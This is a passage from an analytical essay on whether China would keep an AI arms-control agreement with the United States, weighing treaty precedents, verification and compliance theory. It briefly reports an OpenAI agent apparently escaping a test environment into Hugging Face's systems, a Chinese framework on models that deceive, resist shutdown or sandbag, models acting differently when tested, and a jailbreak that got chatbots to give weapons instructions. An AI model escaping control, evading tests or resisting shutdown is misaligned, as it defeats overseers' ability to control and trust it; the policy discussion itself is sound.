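In September he added a historical argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He writes that Washington and Moscow signed treaties limiting strategic weapons either when they were roughly equal or after one of them had decided it could not win. His main example of the second case is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the Americans kept the sea- and air-launched missiles, where they led. Mikhail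 Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded that the Soviet Union could not afford the race.

The INF Treaty supports McGuire's argument about why a weaker state signs more than the argument about whether it keeps complying. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Russia had new leaders by then, had recovered some of its strength, and no longer liked the bargain. China might do the same if it complied only because it was behind. Still, the treaty worked for about two decades, and an AI agreement that lasted half as long would be valuable.

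McGuire's plan has other weak points. He says an agreement today would be impossible to verify, yet he expects China to fear detection once the American lead is wide. Better models might help US intelligence agencies find hidden data centres, but they might also help China hide them. It is also unclear why the United States would agree to limits when it was two years ahead. McGuire himself says no leading state has ever given up its overall advantage in an arms control agreement.

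The pressure would also have to work quickly. In September McGuire put the American lead at six months to a year, not clearly different from the spring. Washington tightened its chip rules again only in mid-November, so it is too early to judge the effect of the new rules. But McGuire also cites warnings from leading American developers that humans could soon lose control of advanced models. If the developers are right, waiting for China to give up the race could take too long.

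Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They also want Washington to be ready to threaten Beijing, but as a way to get a mutual deal.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby raised a different objection when he debated McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but has come to doubt them. He argued that by treating China as the enemy, Washington had lost a possible partner in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answered that Biden officials had considered managing the technology jointly with China but rejected the idea, because they thought it much riskier than a large American lead and did not expect Beijing to act in good faith.

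That was a defensible judgment, but it means nobody found out whether China would have cooperated. The first of these controls came in October 2022, before the two governments had held any official talks on AI. China's later reluctance may be partly a response to the controls, so McGuire can't treat all of it as evidence of a fixed attitude to arms control.

### Signing in order to cheat

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They say that China strongly wants an AI treaty because it intends to cheat and because slowing everyone else down helps the country that is behind. They reject AI arms control altogether and want the United States to deny China chips, software and expertise, and to develop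 AI as fast as possible. They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the article's middle section, on the current state of AI, which comes after their claim about China's intentions.

Dodge and Hochberg offer little direct evidence of those intentions. They point to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet violations during the Cold War, China's conduct in trade, and a 2025 Chinese plan that called for international cooperation on AI. The plan shows that Beijing wants a say in the rules, but so do many governments that don't intend to break them.

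If Beijing plans to cheat on an AI agreement, it has passed up some good opportunities. It could have praised Amodei's slowdown and let public pressure build on American developers while Chinese developers carried on. It could also have signed the American declaration on military AI in 2023 or proposed a treaty at one of the 2026 summits. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that China wants to cheat only on a text it has written itself, and could point to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China founded with 28 other countries in July. But that organisation has no power to slow American companies.

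Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to be eager for an agreement, while McGuire expects it to refuse. Critics of China sometimes use both arguments. They then treat both an offer and a refusal from Beijing as bad faith, so nothing China did could count against their view.

A more plausible worry is that China would sign in good faith and cheat later, when a particular model seemed too valuable to give up. McGuire similarly thinks China would be unlikely to abide by real limits even if it accepted them, and he cites what he considers its poor record on arms control. Dodge and Hochberg also write that China will take part only as far as its leaders see a comparative advantage in doing so. That is true of many states and many treaties, and the same self-interest would keep China in the agreement if the terms made cheating do China more harm than good.

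### The naval and biological weapons precedents

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes talks but opposes signing any agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* uses two historical cases to argue that formal limits hurt the countries that honour them. In one case, a party left a treaty and built what it liked, and in the other, a party stayed in and cheated.

The first case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. According to R Street, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other countries had spent years designing their navies around the limits. But Japan gave notice in December 1934, as the treaty allowed, and the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, so the other powers had two years' warning. An AI treaty would probably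 also allow countries to withdraw lawfully.

Japan's reason for leaving the treaty matters more for AI. The treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States. Japan's chief delegate accepted this partly because he knew his country could not afford a race with America, but many Japanese naval officers resented the limit and eventually persuaded the government to reject it. Japan, like the Soviet Union in 1987, accepted inferior terms when it was weak, and a later government rejected them. China might do the same with an agreement that keeps it in second place.

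The second case is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. This is the best evidence that a state may sign with no intention of complying. It also shows that a one-party government could hide a huge violation for years, even though many scientists worked on it. But R Street overstates how much the treaty disadvantaged the countries that obeyed it. Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States would have had no biological weapons even without the treaty.

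Both cases show how powers other than China behaved, one under a treaty that allowed withdrawal and the other under a treaty that almost nobody could check. R Street's main argument is that an AI agreement could not be verified, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from one that broke the rules. If that is right, Beijing has as much reason as Washington to refuse to sign.

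The two governments are already following R Street's advice. The dialogue and incident channel they announced in September have no verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes. This arrangement prevents China from gaining a lead by secretly breaking a treaty while the United States complies, but it leaves Chinese developers free to openly build the systems a treaty would ban.

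### Whether the same text would bind the United States more

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that an AI treaty would have unequal effects. They write that Americans would more or less obey it, because the rule of law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, while Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. The effects could be unequal even if China had not planned to cheat.

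American courts do much less to enforce treaties than this suggests. Many treaties and executive agreements contain provisions that bind the United States under international law but that judges cannot enforce until Congress passes a law to implement them (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, Congressional Research Service). The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2008 in *Medellín v. Texas* (quoted in Brooklyn Law School's *Treaty Research Guide*). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of José Medellín and other Mexicans on death row, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas, and added that Congress could implement such treaties but had not done so here. Texas executed Medellín that August. A president could have the same trouble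 with an AI agreement if Congress did not act.

Trade is also a bad example for Dodge and Hochberg, who say that countries outside China enforce trade treaties as a matter of law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994* shows that when Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it denied effect to any part that conflicted with US law. The U.S. Code also bars anyone except the US government from suing under those agreements, so a foreign exporter cannot use them against the US government in an American court.

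The Chemical Weapons Convention suits their argument better, because it allows inspectors into private plants and Congress passed a law to implement it. That law forbids anyone to wilfully refuse an authorised inspection, but the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019) lets the president deny any inspection he thinks may threaten national security. The convention gives its parties no such right when another party demands an inspection on suspicion of cheating. If Congress wrote an AI law the same way, American companies would have to admit inspectors, but the president could still keep inspectors out of the most sensitive data centres.

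No such law exists for AI. The June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary access, so if Trump agreed to cap training compute now, an American developer could probably ignore the cap without breaking domestic law.

China's constitution does not say what force treaties have in domestic law, and its courts are not independent of the party. But the government has other ways to control developers. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that binding rules already let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. A newer framework covers models that improve themselves or escape from test environments, but it is only guidance. A model that a company or the army kept for its own use might fall outside the binding rules. Beijing could still order a company to stop,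 perhaps sooner than Congress could pass a law.

A better version of the claim is that Beijing could probably make its companies comply, but few people in China could expose the government if it told those companies not to. American officials who wanted to cheat would have to rely on private companies whose employees can talk to reporters, members of Congress and lawyers. They could still run a classified programme, but with a greater risk of exposure. This puts the United States at a disadvantage, which comes much more from its openness than from its courts.

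### Using safety talks to gain technology

McGuire's suspicion that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology has some support. China has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI, according to Hindustan Times. American officials also allege that it sends spies to unofficial meetings between the two countries' experts. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese developers of systematically extracting data from American models to train their own. China's commerce ministry defended the method, known as distillation, as normal industry practice.

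Chinese companies almost certainly want American technology. But McGuire describes them getting it through distillation, smuggling and renting chips through the cloud, which all seem much more useful for that purpose than a meeting of officials. The US government can also keep technology off the agenda, as it did in Geneva and as McGuire recommends. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* gives similar advice about access to American models.

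China has not taken every American chip on offer, either. In January 2026 the Trump administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers. Months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sale was final and that China's policy was one of the obstacles, according to The Washington Times. Beijing may have wanted to protect its own chipmakers or hold out for something better. A Chinese government adviser told The Economist that Beijing may no longer feel it needs to link AI talks to chips, after a run of impressive Chinese models since April.

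A binding agreement could reveal more secrets than talks do, because inspectors learn about the sites they visit. When Washington and Moscow discussed a full nuclear test ban in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that inspections gave reassurance but also opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspections. The same article suggests that a country that is behind in AI might welcome monitoring that the leader would refuse. Chinese inspections of American data centres could therefore be a bigger problem for Washington than talks with Chinese diplomats in Geneva.

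Former American officials interviewed by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, say that Washington, too, would gain valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, even from talks without inspections.

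## The view that China could be a lasting party, and Beijing's doubts about Washington

China would have good reason to keep an AI agreement if its leaders believed that an uncontrolled system could hurt them as badly as it could hurt Americans. Some of them have talked this way for years. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that people needed to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superhuman AI.

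MIRI chose quotations that support its case, and a government can fear a technology without wanting a treaty on it. The argument that China could be a lasting party is stronger if complying would serve China's interests regardless of what its officials say.

### China's own reasons to comply

China's most believable motive for keeping an agreement is fear of terrorists and criminals. Anyone who can use an AI model to break into power grids threatens Chinese grids too, and Beijing gains nothing by letting such people have the model. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks misuse by these groups is the best subject for early cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao suggests that the two governments agree on which kinds of infrastructure need protection and draw up voluntary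 lists of unacceptable cyber activities. Xiao also cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

But keeping capable models away from criminals might require China to limit the open release of its models, which it values. Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many of their models, so anyone can download them and try to remove the safeguards. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, argued in late 2025 that Xi had backed open source too publicly for Beijing to reverse course. That is probably too strong, since Beijing could hold back the few most dangerous models and leave the rest open. Its willingness to do that would be better evidence of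 its fear of misuse than any speech.

The Communist Party's concern for stability is a second motive. Beijing has dismissed American talk of rogue AI as fearmongering and worries more that people will use AI to tear society apart, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The party would want to prevent forged videos and attacks on water supplies whether or not Washington did, so it can deal with many of these dangers at home without a treaty. It needs a treaty mainly for dangers from abroad, such as an American system that escapes into Chinese networks.

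The party's idea of safety also differs from the one American negotiators have in mind. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and China Media Project argues that in official use it often means the political security of the regime. Its main example is a set of national standards, in effect since November 2025, that lists 31 risks developers must guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One of the bodies behind the standards also helped write sample test questions, which check whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

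When the group's researchers asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two gave stock answers about government policy. In later tests, a well-known trick got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making anthrax and explosives. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before, according to China Media Project. The two Chinese models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But at the time, Chinese developers were better at censoring political content than at blocking weapons instructions.

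Official usage has broadened since then. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published a new version of its safety framework. According to MIRI, it covers models that deceive people, resist being shut down or deliberately do badly on tests. A treaty could avoid much of the confusion by naming such dangers, because a promise to keep AI "safe" would let Beijing count censorship as compliance.

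The remaining motive is to slow a race that China isn't leading. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a reason for China to sign and cheat, but it could also be a reason to comply, because cheating might free the Americans from their own limits. There is little sign that Beijing sees it this way. In late November 2026, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, ridiculed an American article that predicted China would panic about AI and restrain its own companies. The commentary contrasted China's fast, steady progress with American arguments over whether to slow down "arbitrarily".

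Many Chinese researchers also think the gap is closing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on the Arena test in March 2026. A country that expects to catch up soon has little reason to ask for a slower race. China's motive to slow the race would probably grow if the American lead widened, as McGuire predicts, but for now it is the weakest of the three.

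### What the statements cost

A public statement is better evidence of what a government will do if the speaker gives something up by making it. Xi gave up very little in his speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". MIRI quotes that passage but leaves out his next sentence, in which he objected to American export controls by urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

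Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. This costs money but brings China influence, and it doesn't restrict Chinese developers.

The *Qiushi* essay of 16 November probably carried more political risk. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) published it (*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") in Chinese in the party's theory journal, whose readers include the officials who are supposed to spread AI through the economy. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI might develop goals people did not intend and threaten human survival. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some people may read the essay as the journal's view and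 not as a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for an "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the warning. The essay recommends starting with non-sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, none of which would slow the development of frontier models. It also blames unnamed countries' export controls for the lack of trust that holds back work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay is therefore good evidence that the party lets its officials read about extreme risks, but much weaker evidence that it would accept limits because of them.

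Chinese scientists have gone further than the government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. He also helps lead China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025. In January 2026 the party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, published his conversation about superintelligence with one of its commentators (彭 and 曾, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*), so the party evidently doesn't regard him as a dissident. But a scientist's signature doesn't commit the state, and Beijing has since rejected an American's proposal for a slowdown.

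Tsinghua scholars are closer to the diplomacy. Xiao criticises both governments and writes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Washington to shape most of it. The criticism of Beijing is mild, but a Chinese scholar gains little by publishing it.

Dong Ting, a colleague of Xiao's, makes the most useful Chinese argument about reliability in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong thinks the two countries can cooperate before they rebuild trust, though people often say that trust must come first, because Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to trust the other. For AI, Dong proposes that third parties run repeatable tests of a model's most dangerous abilities before release. After release, records that nobody can secretly alter would show which model ran and what it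 did. Cryptography could let outsiders check some of this without seeing the model.

Dong admits that these methods are immature and that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The checks would therefore have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, on the assumption that states might try to evade them.

This argument doesn't require Americans to believe anything Chinese officials say. If Beijing adopted the proposal, it would also have to accept outside testing of its own country's models. But Dong doesn't say who could examine what inside China, and the proposal has no known official endorsement. Beijing could show it was serious by delaying a Chinese model on safety grounds at another country's request, or by telling Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese laboratory. It is not publicly known to have done either.

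### Beijing's terms and its new organisation

China has stated its terms fairly consistently since October 2023, when its Foreign Ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative. It wants the UN at the centre, with an international institution to govern AI. It wants every country to have an equal right to develop AI and to choose how to regulate it. It also objects to export controls that single out particular countries. Its July 2025 plan, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good", which makes any restriction on access look unfair.

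Some of these terms would make compliance easier for China. A government is more likely to keep limits that apply equally to its rival, and China would avoid the foreign supervision it resents if it could regulate its own companies. The demand about export controls is much harder to meet, because if Beijing made their removal a condition, Washington would have to give up its main source of leverage before knowing whether China would comply.

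The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is the closest thing China has to a treaty on its own terms. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa and most of South-East Asia. No member of the Group of Seven or the European Union signed, as The Business Times' *Waico* notes. Iran agreed to join in August, and the number of founding members has since risen to 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

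Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and the Foreign Ministry says China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, and as of early December it is unclear whether a third state has ratified. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia. The members have nonetheless held a first summit in Beijing.

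WAICO is a binding agreement on AI that China has ratified, but it requires little of its members. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, lists functions such as helping members build AI capacity, matching supply with demand, sharing best practices and aligning technical standards. It covers only civilian AI, so it would not cover the military understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. A member can leave with a year's notice. Magliveras thinks the organisation might later produce binding rules on AI, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Until it does, China's membership cannot show whether China would keep a rule that went against its interests.

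Sceptics think these terms serve China's diplomacy and its exports. China Media Project reads China's 2017 AI plan as putting national standing ahead of security and economic growth. It also quotes an official commentary saying that a Chinese safety framework would win foreign trust and lay the foundation for Chinese AI "to expand globally". At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official asked for non-discriminatory access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Members without frontier developers are bound to care more about access than limits.

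The sceptics are largely right about Beijing's motives, but Washington's are mixed too. Fudan University cites a Reuters report of an interview in which Bessent said that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Dong complains that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy, because US institutions write the standards and then use them to justify export controls. A state can want influence and still keep an agreement that gives it some. It matters more whether Beijing would accept limits on its own developers in return, which WAICO doesn't ask it to do.

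In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Beijing risked nothing by inviting the United States, since Trump was certain to dislike a Chinese-led body headquartered in Shanghai.

### The American record of leaving

Chinese officials often accuse the United States of breaking treaties and quitting international groups, and they have plenty of examples. In four of them, Washington left an important agreement and gave a reason.

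| Agreement | When the United States left | The American reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972, which limited US and Soviet missile defences | George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 | The treaty allowed withdrawal, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the US needed defences against smaller hostile states |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions | Trump left in May 2018 | The deal was a political commitment without Senate approval, its main limits would expire, and it did not restrict Iran's missiles |
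| INF Treaty, 1987 | Trump gave notice in February 2019 and left in August | Russia had already broken it, and NATO allies agreed |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | The US left in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, and left again in January 2026 | The agreement allowed withdrawal, and Trump thought it burdened Americans while going easy on China |

The reply on the INF Treaty is the strongest, because no state has to keep a treaty that the other party is violating. But American officials also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned, so Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to leave anyway. The reply on Iran is the weakest. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, and Trump left the deal because he thought Barack Obama had made a bad bargain. China was a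 party to the deal and saw this first-hand.

Three of the four exits were lawful under the agreements' own terms, and the fourth agreement, the Iran deal, was not legally binding. But the US commitments to the Iran and Paris agreements did not outlast a change of president. The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years, under six presidents, before a seventh decided that it no longer suited American interests.

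Senate approval of an AI treaty would not assure Beijing that the United States would stay in it. The Senate had approved both the ABM and INF treaties, and presidents later withdrew from them without asking for its consent. In 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, but no court has ruled on whether such a law is constitutional.

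Americans can also point to agreements they have kept. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, 26 years after it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. It missed the original deadline by more than a decade, but nobody in Washington seriously tried to abandon the work under any of the five presidents who held office in that time. However, the US had little desire to keep those weapons, whereas an AI agreement would restrict something that presidents of both parties want.

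American policy on AI itself has changed quickly. In October 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, China signed a joint statement that the United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance said there that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry. By June 2026 Trump had issued his own order asking for early access to frontier models.

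Chip policy has been even less steady. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and decided to allow them again that July. It cleared the more powerful H200 in January 2026, then tightened its rules again in November.

Trump's defenders can fairly say that none of this broke a promise to China. Biden's order was domestic policy, and every new government changes some of its predecessor's policies. But the official AI talks also lapsed after Trump took office. A Fudan University paper calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity, and says China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it thinks Washington could cut off. A Chinese planner could apply the same reasoning to a treaty that Washington might abandon.

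### Why an expected exit weakens compliance

A state that complies with an agreement gives up something now in return for the other side's restraint in later years. If it expects the other side to leave soon, it expects less of that restraint.

Suppose that each year of mutual restraint is worth one unit to China, and that the United States has the same chance, *p*, of staying in the agreement for each further year. China can then expect an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more years of American restraint, which is 19 years if *p* is 95% and three if it is 75%. Suppose also that China could make a one-off gain worth five units by secretly training a forbidden model, but that the United States would find out within a year and end the agreement. China does better by complying if *p* is 95% and by cheating if it is 75%, even though its character, its laws and its gain from cheating are the same in both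 cases.

The danger would be greatest around changes of president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Chinese leaders might prepare for a successor's withdrawal by stockpiling chips or keeping a large training run ready to start. American intelligence agencies would see some of those preparations and could take them for a planned breakout. Washington would then have more reason to withdraw, as Beijing had feared.

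The Iran deal shows part of this process. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about a year after Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, while European governments tried to save the economic benefits they had promised. When they largely failed, Iran began in mid-2019 to exceed the limits in stages, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%. Russia reacted faster when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The next day, it said it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force.

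An American exit doesn't always have this effect. China stayed in the Paris Agreement after both American withdrawals because it had its own reasons to build clean energy and the agreement let it set its own targets. An AI agreement against terrorist misuse might also survive an American exit, because China would still want to stop terrorists. A cap on training compute almost certainly would not, because each month of Chinese restraint would put American developers further ahead.

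A year's notice would help a little, because China could restart its own programme before American developers were free to exceed the cap, provided that Washington honoured it. Secret cheating gives no warning, which is why American officials worry about it more than about a Chinese withdrawal. An American president who expected China to cheat, or to leave the agreement after Xi, would in turn have less reason to hold back American companies.

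## The view that the terms matter more than the signatory

Some researchers think the analysis should start with an agreement's terms rather than China's trustworthiness. They hold that states, whatever their form of government, keep agreements when doing so benefits them more than cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect some governments to see a strategic benefit in violating an AI agreement, so they want the parties to verify compliance "rather than relying on goodwill". Dong similarly argues that proof can stand in for trust.

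If this view is right, two enemies could keep a well-designed treaty for decades, but some AI treaties would fail whoever signed them, even the United States and its closest allies. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about which terms lead states to comply. Some stress clear rules and practical help, and others stress punishment.

### Why states might tend to comply

International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that nobody has proved this and nobody could. For example, Iraq always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, but nobody can weigh that against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as untestable.

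They still think it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply. Governments choose which treaties to sign, often after years of bargaining among their own ministries, so most treaties already fit the parties' interests. Once a rule exists, officials save effort by following it, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who regard the rule as binding.

When states fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes mostly blame the treaty's vague wording, a lack of means, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controlled. Most of the others were developing countries that could not gather the data without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

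Some violations are deliberate. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but the Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. The United States also tested limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during construction, although a 1972 agreement banned deliberate concealment.

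Chayes and Chayes compare this tolerance to the way police ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. The parties to an AI treaty could probably tolerate late incident reports in the same way, but even one secret training run would be harder to tolerate if it produced a system nobody else could match.

### How much a treaty asks

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with international agreements but doubt that this proves much. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose which rules to accept, and they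 seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect everyone to break.

They argue that a better measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Some well-known treaties were shallow. SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet agreement, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

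Deeper treaties need heavier punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a cheater expects the other country to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even if a cheater expects the other country to end cooperation permanently, the largest cut that will hold is only about 37%.

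The best real example for this view is oil tankers, because the same industry faced two sets of terms. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges were roughly three to thirty times the limit. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but inspectors could easily see whether a ship had them. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied. This is good evidence that terms can change behaviour, though a great power can't be detained the way a ship can.

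The threat of punishment must also be credible. NIPP (2026), a paper from the institute where Dodge works, argues that Washington dislikes calling out violations and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk case partly fits this description, but the United States also tied progress on later arms agreements to the radar dispute, and Moscow eventually gave way.

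The two schools are closer than they seem. Chayes and Chayes write that if violations are endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of the states bound by it. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Clear definitions and technical help might be enough for an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods. A cap on training compute would be a much deeper commitment, and Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument there.

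### Monitoring that reveals too much

Nobody can punish a violation without detecting it, but the monitoring needed to detect it may deter states from joining an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough for one state to catch the other cheating, but not so much that the first state could use the information to win a war or an arms race. They argue that sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

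Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors who investigated the weapons would have learned how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. China or the United States might also refuse inspectors for reasons that have nothing to do with cheating.

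Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that both sides will accept. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. For the INF Treaty they asked for access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

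How hard an agreement is to verify depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 weapons technologies on two features. If military and civilian uses look alike, a state needs more monitoring to detect a violation. If the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Nuclear plants can make fuel or bomb material with the same equipment, but they are separate from most other military and industrial sites, so governments have accepted inspectors there. In the 1970s, satellites became hard both to classify as military or civilian and to separate from other military and industrial activity. The superpowers then failed three times to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could have approached a satellite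 to sabotage it as easily as to repair it. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems a "dead zone" for arms control, though they don't claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate.

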